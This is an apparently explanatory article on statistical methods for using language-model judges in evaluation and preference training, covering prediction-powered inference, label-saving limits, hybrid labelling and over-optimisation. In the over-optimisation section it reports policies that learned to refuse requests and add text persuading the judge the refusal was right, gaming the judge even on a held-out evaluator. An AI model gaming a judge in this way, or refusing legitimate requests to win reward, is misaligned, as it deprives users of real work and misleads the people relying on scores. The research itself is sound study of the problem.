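A judge that agrees with human labels 85% of the time on each of two models can rank model B above model A even when A is better by 25 points. Each model's score can be wrong by up to 15 points in either direction, so 85% agreement alone guarantees the right order only when the true scores differ by more than 30 points. To guarantee the order of two models that are 2 points apart, agreement would have to be above 99% for both.

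Real errors are rarely so one-sided, but a judge's errors come close when it evaluates models better than itself. When a better model correctly answers a question that the judge gets wrong, the judge marks the answer as a mistake. Dorner and colleagues prove that, on questions with two possible answers, the judge ranks the models in exactly the reverse order if each of them correctly answers every question the judge does, and more. They also used Llama-3-70B's answers as the answer key for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Llama was right on 79% of the questions, but scoring with its answers badly scrambled the ranking of ten leading models from mid-2024.

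High agreement isn't necessary for an accurate ranking either. In another test on MMLU, a simulated judge that was right only 60% of the time, with random errors, kept the ranking almost intact.

### How the calibration set drives the uncertainty

A developer doesn't know the judge's sensitivity and specificity in advance and has to estimate them from a calibration set, which both people and the judge have labelled. Suppose people approve $m_1$ of its items and reject $m_0$. If the number of other judge verdicts is unlimited, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

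$$\frac{1}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}\left[\frac{(1-h)^2\,q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \frac{h^2\,q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right]$$

For the example judge and a calibration set of 100 approved and 100 rejected items, this gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±9 points. Halving that margin takes four times as many labels. A margin of ±5 points takes about 640 labels. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both only 0.6, the same margin would take about 9,200. The factor in front of the brackets causes most of that increase, because the correction magnifies every small error when the judge is close to guessing.

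In one example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. That example is unusually favourable because its raw score of 0.30 corrects to exactly 0, and the method cuts off the part of the interval below zero.

The added noise can make a ranking worse when the judge already ranks models well and the calibration set is small. Lee and colleagues ranked six models from 2023 by their win rates on Chatbot Arena, using 10% of the human votes for calibration, and repeated this with 100 random splits of the data. With Gemini 3 Flash as judge, the raw scores never gave the same order as the human votes, while the corrected scores did in 37% of splits. With GPT-4.1, the raw scores gave the right order in 86% of splits and the corrected scores in only 46%. When 40% of the votes went to calibration, the corrected scores did better, giving the right order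 in 75% of splits compared with 61% for the raw scores.

Averaging the 200 human labels without any judge is simpler, and in the example it gives a margin of about ±7 points, which is narrower than the ±9 from the correction.

### Prediction-powered inference

The correction above uses human labels only to estimate how often the judge is wrong, and does not use the share of responses that people approved. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses both. In its basic form, it averages the judge's scores over many items, then subtracts the judge's average error on the human-labelled ones.

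Suppose the judge approves 60% of 10,000 responses. People label 200 others, chosen at random, and approve 104 of them (52%), while the judge approves 124 (62%). The judge's rate is 10 points too high on these 200, so PPI lowers its 60% to 50%. This is below the human average of 52% because the 200 responses were slightly better than usual, as the judge's higher approval rate on them suggests.

If the judge is poor, its scores are a noisy guide to how unusual the sample was, and adjusting by the full 2 points may be too much. A tuned version, known as PPI++, adds a weight $\lambda$:

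$$\hat{h} = \bar{y} + \lambda\,(\bar{s}_{\text{large}} - \bar{s}_{\text{labelled}})$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the average human label, and the other two terms are the judge's average scores on the large set and on the labelled items. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives basic PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. With unlimited judge scores, the best $\lambda$ is the covariance of human and judge scores divided by the variance of the judge's scores. For the example judge, this $\lambda$ is 0.625, which gives a corrected score of 50.75%.

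The table compares the methods for the example judge, assuming unlimited judge verdicts and a true score of 50%.

| Method | 95% margin with 200 human labels | Human labels for a margin of ±5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.9 points | 384 |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | ±8.9 points | 640 |
| Basic PPI | ±6.0 points | 292 |
| Tuned PPI | ±5.5 points | 240 |

The order of the last three rows holds in general. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that for yes-or-no scores, basic PPI always has lower variance than the sensitivity and specificity correction unless the judge is perfect. Tuned PPI has the lowest variance of any standard method. These results assume large samples and a calibration set drawn at random from the same responses.

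The methods were also tested on Chatbot Arena votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. The sum of the judges' sensitivity and specificity ranged from 1.14 to 1.46, where 1 means guessing and 2 means perfect. With about 41 to 49 human labels per comparison, the 90% intervals for the win rate were 27 to 30 points wide with tuned PPI, 35 to 44 with basic PPI, and 76 to 96 with the sensitivity and specificity correction.

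By the standard formula, 41 to 49 human labels without any judge would give intervals about 24 to 26 points wide, so the judges did not noticeably reduce the number of human labels needed in this test. Tuning mostly prevented them from making the estimate worse, though Chen and colleagues present the test as a clear win for tuned PPI.

### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues measure the benefit of a judge by a saving factor. A factor of 2 means that 100 human labels with the judge are as informative as 200 without it. For yes-or-no scores, they prove that no unbiased method can exceed

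$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's scores and people's scores. Tuned PPI reaches this limit when judge scores are unlimited. The quantity $\rho^2$ is the share of the variation in human scores that the judge's scores explain. Free judge scores can remove the uncertainty from that share, but only human labels can reduce the rest. In the running example, $\rho^2$ is 0.375, so the factor is 1.6, and 240 labels do the work of 384.

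Their main result is that the factor can't exceed 2 when the judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging. Suppose people approve 900 of a model's 1,000 responses, and a judge agrees with them on 90% of items. The judge makes 100 errors, as many as there are bad responses. If it approves everything, its agreement is 90% but its verdicts contain no information. In a much better case, it catches all 100 bad responses and all its errors are false alarms. Then half of its 200 rejections are right, $\rho^2$ is 0.44 and the factor is 1.8. As the model and the judge both approach perfect accuracy, the best possible factor approaches 2.

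The proof depends on several assumptions:

- Human scores are yes or no, and people label a random sample of items.
- The method is unbiased and uses only the scores, without modelling how the judge's errors depend on the prompt.
- The judge's agreement with people is at least 50% but no higher than the model's true score.

The last assumption is reasonable when judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. If checking is much easier, the judge may be more accurate than the model, which raises the limit. For tuned PPI, a judge that makes half as many errors as the model could give a factor of up to 4.

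The assumption doesn't hold for most close comparisons of two models. If people prefer each model half the time, the true score is 50%, and any useful judge agrees with people more often than that. The general formula still applies, and the table shows it for two evenly matched models and a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity.

| Agreement with people | Correlation $\rho$ | Largest saving factor | Human labels that do the work of 1,000 |
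|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.4 | 1.2 | 840 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 1.6 | 640 |
| 85% | 0.7 | 2.0 | 510 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 2.8 | 360 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 5.3 | 190 |

GPT-4's 85% agreement with people on MT-Bench, excluding ties, therefore corresponds to a factor of just under 2. Because people agree with each other only 81% of the time, even a judge that always picked the more popular response would reach a factor of only about 2.6, which is lower than the factors in the last rows.

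### Tests of the limit

On MMLU, Dorner and colleagues treated the judge's answers as the answer key and calculated the largest possible saving factor for each pair of judge and model. The factor stayed below 2, and often well below it, except when the strongest models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 judged six models and the true scores came from expert votes, the factor sometimes came close to 2 but never reached it. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it stayed below 2 even when the strongest model tested judged the weakest.

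They then looked for ways around the limit. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its single best answer helped in every case. With Llama 3.1 405B as judge, the factor rose slightly above 2 for Llama-3-70B, a somewhat weaker model, but stayed below 2 for the stronger Claude 3.5. Correcting the judge separately for each of MMLU's 57 subjects rarely helped much. The factor exceeded 2 in six subjects when Claude judged GPT-4, and in one when Llama 3.1 405B did.

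Newer judges are more accurate than these, but the models that developers most want to evaluate have improved too, and the limit depends on how the judge compares with the model. Newer judges have hardly improved on human preferences, so there is less reason to expect larger savings there.

### When a corrected judge beats people alone

Lee and colleagues found that the sensitivity and specificity correction sometimes gives a more precise score than averaging the same number of human labels. This is consistent with the factor-of-two limit because both results describe the same boundary.

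With unlimited judge verdicts and a random calibration set, tuned PPI is equivalent to combining two separate estimates: the plain human average and the score from the sensitivity and specificity correction. When independent estimates are combined in the best way, their precisions (one divided by the variance) add up:

$$\frac{1}{V_{\text{tuned PPI}}} = \frac{1}{V_{\text{people}}} + \frac{1}{V_{\text{correction}}}$$

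In the running example, the variances for a single human label are 0.25 for the human average and 0.417 for the correction. The precisions, 4 and 2.4, add up to 6.4. This is 1.6 times the precision of the human average alone, the same saving factor as before. The factor exceeds 2 exactly when the correction is more precise than the human average, that is, when $\rho^2$ is above one half. For evenly matched models and a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, this requires agreement above about 85.4%.

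Lee and colleagues compared seven judges with this boundary, using Chatbot Arena votes on Alpaca-13B, a weak model from 2023. None crossed it, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini crossed it when estimating GPT-4's win rate. This is consistent with the theorem, which rules out such savings only when the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges. GPT-4.1-mini is two years newer than GPT-4, and comparing responses may be easier on this benchmark than on Chatbot Arena.

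A judge below the boundary shouldn't replace the human average, but tuned PPI can still combine the two and get some benefit, provided the judge's scores correlate with people's and there are enough labels to estimate how much weight to give the judge.

### Calibrating on one model and judging another

PPI usually can't use labels for one model to correct the judge's scores for another, because the judge's average error depends on how good the responses are. Suppose the example judge is calibrated on a model whose true score is 0.75. Its mistaken approvals and rejections cancel out, so its average error is zero. PPI would then leave the raw score of 0.60 unchanged for the model whose true score is 0.50. The judge's sensitivity and specificity would still be 0.9 and 0.7, so the older correction would give the right score. Lee and colleagues consider this ability to reuse labels across models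 the older correction's main advantage.

The advantage disappears if the judge's error rates differ between models. Suppose model B also has a true score of 0.50, but its bad responses are more convincing, so the judge's specificity is 0.6 instead of 0.7. Its raw score is 0.65. Correcting it with the rates from the first model gives (0.65 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6, or 0.58. The correction therefore widens the gap between two equally good models from 5 points to 8.

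*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this problem in real data. It compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, using Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B as judges. The answer key supplied the true scores. The table shows Gemma 3's estimated lead in percentage points, with the results for Mistral Large first.

| Subject | True lead | Raw judge scores | Sensitivity and specificity, shared calibration | Tuned PPI, calibrated on each model |
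|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.3 | −4.6, −3.8 | −8.9, −5.7 | −0.9, −0.8 |
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7, −11.5 | −33.0, −21.8 | +14.9, +13.7 |

In biology, shared calibration put the worse model ahead by 22 to 33 points, and the 95% confidence intervals excluded zero. The raw scores were also wrong, but by less. Tuned PPI put the better model ahead but overstated its lead by about 10 points, perhaps because the calibration items were not typical of the rest.

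Fiedler recommends checking Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, separately for each model. With Mistral Large as judge, the index for biology was 0.09 for Gemma 3 and 0.38 for Qwen, and a difference that large is a good reason not to share calibration between models. For mathematics, the indices were 0.40 and 0.52, a difference small enough to be chance, but shared calibration still gave Qwen a false lead. A small difference therefore doesn't make sharing safe, especially when the models are close.

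The check requires some human labels for every model. If each of ten models needs 200 labels, the total is 2,000, and the judge saves at most a modest fraction of the cost of a human-only comparison.

### Assuming only bounds on the judge's errors

With very few human labels, estimates of a judge's sensitivity and specificity can be far from the truth. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) limits this error by requiring sensitivity and the false-positive rate (1 minus specificity) to each stay within a range. It estimates the true score and both rates together, choosing the values within those limits that make the observed human and judge labels most likely.

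In the paper, the ranges come from the human-labelled items, though they could also come from earlier experience with the judge. For example, if the judge catches 17 of 20 known failures, the method restricts the estimate of its catch rate to between roughly 0.7 and 0.9. The ranges narrow as labels accumulate. They are 75% intervals, so one or both true rates will often fall outside them. Restricting the estimates this way adds some bias but reduces random error.

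This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that treat all items alike. Dividing the items by the judge's confidence and fitting each group separately reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. Both gains were largest when labels were scarce. If squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, they are equivalent to having at most about 10% and 43% more labels. Ranges estimated from the same labels add no new information, so the basic version's modest gain isn't surprising. Reliable bounds from another source might help more, but bounds from a different model would carry the risk that Fiedler describes.

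### Which items should people label?

To compare two models, people and the judge should usually score both models on the same prompts. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) studied this approach for machine translation. The share of human labels saved is approximately the squared correlation between the judge's score differences and people's. If the correlation is 0.63, the judge saves about 40% of the labels. Even a judge that consistently scores the worse translation higher can save labels, because the human labels can be used to detect that its scores are reversed.

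*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends first using the judge's scores to organise a simple human sample, and adding further correction only if the improvement justifies its full cost. In the running example, the judge approves 60% of responses, so a developer with 200 labels can randomly sample 120 responses from those it approved and 80 from those it rejected. People would approve about 75% of the first group and 12.5% of the second, so the estimated overall approval rate is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.50. This estimate is a plain average of the human labels, and its margin of ±5.5 points is the same as with tuned PPI.

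Lee and colleagues suggest another way to allocate labels for their correction. The developer starts with a pilot of about ten approved and ten rejected items, then collects more of whichever kind adds more uncertainty. This is hard to do exactly, because nobody knows whether people will approve an item until they label it.

A developer may want to know how closely a judge's ratings follow people's, rather than how good a model is. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) uses other model judges to choose which items people should label. It draws 20 random subsets, calculates how strongly the judge correlates with the other models in each, and selects the subset where this correlation is closest to that on the full dataset. People then label only that subset. Across 15 datasets and four measures of correlation, this reduced the estimate's average error by 18.7% compared with a random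 subset, equivalent to needing 32.5% fewer labels. The method works only if a subset that is typical of the judge's agreement with other models is also typical of its agreement with people, and the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased.

Most versions of PPI assume that earlier human verdicts don't affect which items people label next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to rankings in which past votes determine which two models people compare next. Without such an adjustment, a developer who stops sampling at random can't rely on the usual confidence intervals.

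## Can model judgements replace human ones in training?

In the best-known direct test, people liked models trained on a model judge's preferences as much as models trained on human ones. That test used models from 2023 and covered only summaries and short dialogues. Later work mostly supports using model judges for the bulk of the labelling and people for the rest. But most of that work also uses model judges to score the results, which can hide the faults that a judge's labels introduce.

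### The first direct comparison

Anthropic researchers introduced reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) in 2022. They trained their reward model on a mixture of human and model labels, so the experiment did not compare the two.

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee and colleagues compared training on human and model judgements for three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. For each task, they took a public dataset of human choices and had Google's PaLM 2 Large label the same pairs. They trained a reward model on each set of labels, then used each reward model to train a policy, starting from the smallest PaLM 2 model. People rated the results on about 2,000 items, with three raters per item.

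| Task and measure | Starting model | Human labels | Model labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: win rate over the starting model | | 73% | 71% |
| The same, adjusted for length | | 61% | 59% |
| Helpful dialogue: win rate over the starting model | | 64% | 63% |
| The same, adjusted for length | | 61% | 61% |
| Harmless dialogue: share of responses rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

When raters compared the two trained policies directly, the one trained on model labels won 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpful dialogue. Both policies wrote longer summaries than the starting model, and length accounted for more than half of their apparent gain. The large difference on harmlessness may have arisen because the raters judged each response separately, while the original annotators had picked the safer of two responses, both of which may sometimes have been harmful.

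Human labels still played a part in the RLAIF policies, because the researchers tested several judge prompts on 3,000 to 4,000 human-labelled examples per task and used the one that agreed best with people. A developer starting a new task without human labels could not choose a prompt this way.

The smallest PaLM 2 model also worked as a judge. When it supplied the labels for summaries, the policy beat its starting model 68% of the time. Skipping the reward model and having the same judge score each response during training raised this to 74%. Adding model labels to the full set of human labels gave no benefit.

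A later test on data from two of the same sources gave a similar result. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO on GPT-4o's labels and another on the original human labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each trained model's responses with those of the supervised starting model on 4,000 test prompts. On summaries, the win rate was 59.2% with GPT-4o's labels and 59.4% with human labels. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the rates were 49.2% and 51.0%, a difference small enough to be chance. Neither set of labels noticeably improved the dialogue model, so the similar win rates there are only weak evidence that GPT-4o's labels can replace human ones.

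### Predicting which pairs need a person

People and models make different mistakes, so a well-chosen mixture of labels might beat either source alone. Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Preferences*, built a router called HyPER that decides which pairs to send to people. They first collected MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs that both crowdworkers and GPT-4 labelled. Having both labels for every pair let them build any mixture they liked and see what it was worth:

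1. They built many mixtures, trained a reward model on each and recorded its score on RewardBench.
2. They fitted a regression that predicts this score from the number of pairs of each kind that went to people. The kinds depend on features such as the length of the prompt or the similarity of the two responses.
3. For a new dataset, the router simulates many ways of dividing the pairs between people and the model, and picks the one with the highest predicted score.

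A quadratic regression of this type has the general form

$$\hat{s} = a + \sum_i b_i n_i + \sum_{i \le j} c_{ij}\, n_i n_j$$

where $n_i$ is the number of pairs of kind $i$ that people label, and $a$, $b_i$ and $c_{ij}$ are fitted constants. The squared terms allow human labels to become less useful as they accumulate, or even harmful. With a single kind of pair, $n$ in thousands and invented constants, the prediction might be $70 + 4n - 0.5n^2$. It would rise from 70 with no human labels to 78 with 4,000, then fall to 76 with 6,000.

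The chosen mixtures scored 7 to 13% higher on RewardBench than all-human or all-model labels. In best-of-N selection, where the reward model picks one of several responses, the gain was 2 to 3%. In *Hybrid preferences*, a blog post about the project, Miranda (2024) adds that about 37% of the human labels were enough to beat a fully human-labelled MultiPref. The router also worked on other preference datasets. Human labels helped most on prompts of moderate complexity or moderate safety concern. Miranda suggests that easy prompts don't need human labels, while the hardest may be as difficult for people as for models.

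HyPER's result doesn't contradict the finding that adding model labels to human ones gave no benefit. Lee and colleagues pooled all the labels, whereas HyPER picks one source for each pair and can leave out human labels that would make the reward model worse. Training the router required both kinds of label for every pair, so the saving depends on whether the router works on new datasets.

### Looking for the judge's mistakes

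RLTHF needs no dataset with both kinds of label. It has a model label everything, then looks for the labels most likely to be wrong:

1. GPT-4o labels all the pairs, and a reward model trains on those labels.
2. The reward model scores the same pairs. A large positive margin means that the label fits the general pattern. A margin near zero or below it suggests a mistake.
3. The method reverses the labels with the most negative margins automatically. People label the next most doubtful pairs.
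4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated several times, and on the model labels with comfortable margins. The cycle then starts again.
5. The last reward model relabels the whole dataset for DPO.

With human labels for 6% of the dialogue pairs and 7% of the summary pairs, the DPO models had win rates of 58.1% on dialogue and 62.3% on summaries, again with Claude as judge. Using the same number of human labels on random pairs gave 52.5% and 59.8%, and using human labels for every pair gave 55.7% and 60.2%. The method therefore appeared to beat full human labelling with about a fifteenth as many human labels.

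However, the "human" labels in this comparison were a reward model's choices. The team considered the original labels too noisy, so they trained a reward model on all of them and reversed every label that differed from its choice, which was 25% of the dialogue labels and 20% of the summary labels. The method therefore trained one reward model to imitate another, which is easier than imitating inconsistent people. Its final dialogue model matched 91.8% of the test labels, while the reward models that Lee and colleagues trained on real human choices matched only 72 to 76% of such choices in the Anthropic data. The 6 to 7% figure is best read as the share of labels needed from a perfectly consistent annotator.

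### Using human labels to guide the judges

*Skywork-Reward-V2* uses human labels mainly as worked examples and as a test. The project, which worked in two stages, collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets, many with labels of doubtful quality, and kept 26 million.

The first stage covered about a million pairs in eight rounds. People labelled a "gold" set, while language models labelled a larger "silver" set. For each silver pair, the judges' prompt included similar gold pairs and their human labels. Several models judged each pair repeatedly, and their votes were combined. A reward model was then trained on the silver set and tested on the gold set.

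The test results determined which pairs to label next. If the reward model gave the human choice in a gold pair a probability $p$ of 0.5 or less, the system fetched eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. If $p$ was higher, it fetched $8(1-p)$ pairs, rounded up, so a probability of 0.7 led to three new pairs and 0.9 to only one. This concentrated labelling on pairs similar to those the reward model judged poorly.

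The second stage used no new human labels. Language models judged only the pairs whose existing label differed from the preference of the best reward model from the first stage, again with human-labelled examples in the prompt. A further filter used a second reward model, trained only on human-checked pairs. The filter kept a pair only if the original label matched the preference of this model and that of either the judges or the first reward model. People who checked samples of the results agreed with 86% of the labels the filter kept and 92% of those it reversed.

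An experiment on an early version of the data separates the effect of data quality from that of quantity. Its scores are averages over reward model benchmarks after the eight rounds of the first stage.

| Treatment of the pairs | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original labels | 72.2 |
| Filtered by a reward model and language models, without human guidance | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 79.0 |
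| Filtered with human guidance, plus rejected pairs with their labels reversed | 83.0 |

Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not make the reward model better than the version trained on the small seed set. About 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. Adding more curated data kept improving performance.

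Separate tests in the first round suggest that most of the benefit of human curation came from careful checking with tools, rather than from people's unaided preferences. Filtering by language models alone raised the score by 0.1, while human curation raised it by 2.3. In another test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses added just 0.4 points. They added 1.1 when they also had model-written notes on what a good response needed, and 3.2 when they had search engines, code execution and language model assistants as well.

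On a private set of human choices, the 8-billion-parameter reward model agreed with people 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o. A Llama model trained with it averaged 40.9 on four chat benchmarks, compared with 34.4 for one trained with the best earlier Skywork reward model, but model judges gave those scores.

### Asking a strong judge only when needed

A reward model is fast but unreliable on unfamiliar text, while a judge that reasons is more accurate but too slow to run on every response in online training. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) combines them by using the judge only when the reward model is uncertain. This reduces the number of judge calls but not the number of human labels needed.

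Their reward model, trained on 6,766 human-labelled pairs, compares two responses and also outputs an uncertainty

$$u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\,\phi^\top \Sigma\,\phi}$$

where $\phi$ is a vector of features of the pair and $\lambda$ is a constant. The matrix $\Sigma$ is small in directions that the training pairs covered well, so $u$ is close to 1 for familiar pairs and larger for unfamiliar ones. If the term after the plus sign is 0.21 for one pair and 0.96 for another, their uncertainties are 1.1 and 1.4. With a threshold of 1.35, only the second pair goes to the judge, DeepSeek-R1. A near tie between two familiar responses stays with the reward model, because a judge can't settle a question on which people are split.

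On RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can disregard style, accuracy rose from 68.0% to 81.9% when the judge handled the 44% of pairs with the highest uncertainty. Accuracy was 77.1% when the judge handled the same number of randomly chosen pairs, and 88.1% when it handled all of them.

The benefit for a trained policy was much smaller. When about 18% of pairs went to the judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model won 29.8% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, compared with 28.5% under random routing and 28.1% without the judge. Differences that small may be noise. The researchers suggest that the same router could send uncertain pairs to people, as a form of active selection.

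### Does a judge that agrees more with people train a better model?

Few studies test this directly, because testing each judge requires a full training run. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes training a separate policy with each judge as the strongest test, but uses a less compute-intensive substitute in which the judge compares eight responses in a knockout tournament.

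Lee and colleagues tried two judge prompts for summaries. The better prompt agreed with people on 78.0% of pairs and the simpler one on 76.1%. Raters preferred the policy trained with the better prompt over the other policy 59% of the time, or about 55% after adjusting for length. That supports the idea that a judge's agreement with people matters. But the reward model trained on the better prompt's labels predicted 74.2% of held-out human choices, compared with 77.9% for the one trained on the simpler prompt's labels.

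Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) report the most thorough test with human raters in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Nine reward models each scored all the responses, and the researchers built a set of preference pairs from each reward model's scores. They then trained one policy on each set with DPO, so the nine policies differed only in the reward model used. Chatbot Arena users cast 12,190 votes without knowing which model was which.

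Only five of the nine policies scored higher than the model they started from. The best scored 1,216 points against the starting model's 1,178, which corresponds to winning about 55% of votes between the two. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-scoring policy.

A reward model's accuracy on individual human choices best predicted how people rated the policy trained with it. The best version of the team's benchmark correlated at about 0.77 with those ratings. A reward model's performance on its weakest categories predicted the ratings better than its average performance did, perhaps because training exploits any weakness. Its accuracy in ranking 20 existing chatbots had almost no value for predicting the ratings.

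RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the result, which is a reason for caution about HyPER, because its router was built to raise that score. But the sample was small, with only nine policies. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The team also compared many measures, which makes the best one look better than it is, and used one starting model and only offline DPO.

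Later studies suggest that agreement is not enough in reinforcement learning. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models on medical and scientific questions. They used GRPO, an algorithm in which the model writes several responses to each prompt and learns from how their scores differ. With gpt-oss-20b as judge, marking each criterion from 0 to 10 was less accurate than marking it true or false, but it produced better policies in seven of eight comparisons, probably because true-or-false marking gives more tied scores. If six of eight responses get the same score, 15 of the 28 pairs are tied and contain no information about which response is better. Most of the gains were small, and models supplied both the verdicts treated as correct and the final grades.

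*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that reason before scoring with judges that don't. After fine-tuning, the two kinds agreed almost equally well with a much larger "gold" judge, gpt-oss-120b. But training against them produced very different policies, because it pushed the policies towards responses on which the judges were wrong.

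### How over-optimisation happens

A judge's score reflects both the quality of a response and the judge's error, and training that selects for high scores increases both. In an invented example, quality and error vary independently among ordinary responses, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One response in 1,000 is an exception, with a quality of −3 but a score of 6 from the judge. The table shows what happens as a developer generates more responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

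| Responses generated | Average score of the winner | Average real quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 16 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 5.5 | −1.1 |

With 16 responses, the bad kind almost never appears, and the top-scoring response is better than average, though only by about half as much as its score suggests. With 1,000, the bad kind appears 63% of the time and gets the top score when it does. The top score keeps rising while the quality of the chosen response falls below where it started. Reinforcement learning can search even harder, since every success makes similar responses more likely. Penalizing movement away from the reference model, or stopping early, limits the search but doesn't correct the judge's errors.

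Liu and colleagues saw this pattern with judges that scored without reasoning. The training judge's scores kept rising while the gold judge's began to fall. Policies trained with reasoning judges continued to score well with the gold judge, but when the researchers read the responses, they found that the policies had learned to refuse requests and add text that persuaded the judge that refusing was right. The judge's prompt already included a rule against such manipulation.

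The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model won about 90% of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash, even though a person would have seen at once that its responses to requests for a story contained no story. This win rate placed it above several much stronger models.

### When related models label the data and score the result

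An evaluation is circular when the scoring judge makes the same errors as the judge that labelled the training data. Suppose a model judge gives higher scores to answers with bullet points, but people don't care about them. Training on its labels makes the policy use more bullet points, which raises the policy's win rate under that judge, although people see no improvement.

The problem is clearest when the same model judges responses during training and grades the final results, as in Google DeepMind's experiment with active selection. Using two models from the same family is also a problem. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the training judge was gpt-oss-20b and the final grader was gpt-oss-120b, so some of the advantage of training with that judge may reflect similarities in how the two models rate responses.

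The RLTHF team had Claude, a judge from another company, score models trained on GPT-4o's labels. That is only a partial remedy, because judges from different companies often make the same mistakes. Tests with known correct answers help catch other damage, such as the loss of accuracy under a weak judge in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, but they can't show whether people like the responses.

### What a check by people needs

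Even a small check by people can be informative. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), four model judges preferred a trained policy to its starting model in 56.7 to 62.0% of blinded comparisons. By majority vote, human raters preferred it in 50.7%, preferred the starting model in 8.7%, and called the rest ties. People confirmed the direction of the improvement but saw no difference more often than the model judges did. The raters were not experts, and the researchers treat the result as only a rough check.

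A test of whether model labels can replace human ones would need more than this:

- The two policies should differ only in who labelled the training pairs. The prompts, responses and number of labels should be the same, and each version needs several training runs.
- The judge that supplied the labels should not help to choose the settings or the stopping point. Lee and colleagues used a model judge to help pick which version of each policy people saw.
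- People who did not label the training data should compare the responses on new prompts, in random order, without knowing which model wrote which. They should be able to declare a tie.
- The comparison should take place at several points in training, because over-optimisation may appear only late.
- The researchers should report differences in length and accuracy on tests with right answers alongside the win rate.

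A developer who trains entirely on model labels can still afford to have people judge the result. Measuring a win rate to within 3 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 1,070 prompts, so comparing two policies costs about 3,200 dollars with three raters per prompt at a dollar per judgement. Labelling a training set of 40,000 pairs at the same rate costs 40,000 dollars, even with only one rater per pair.
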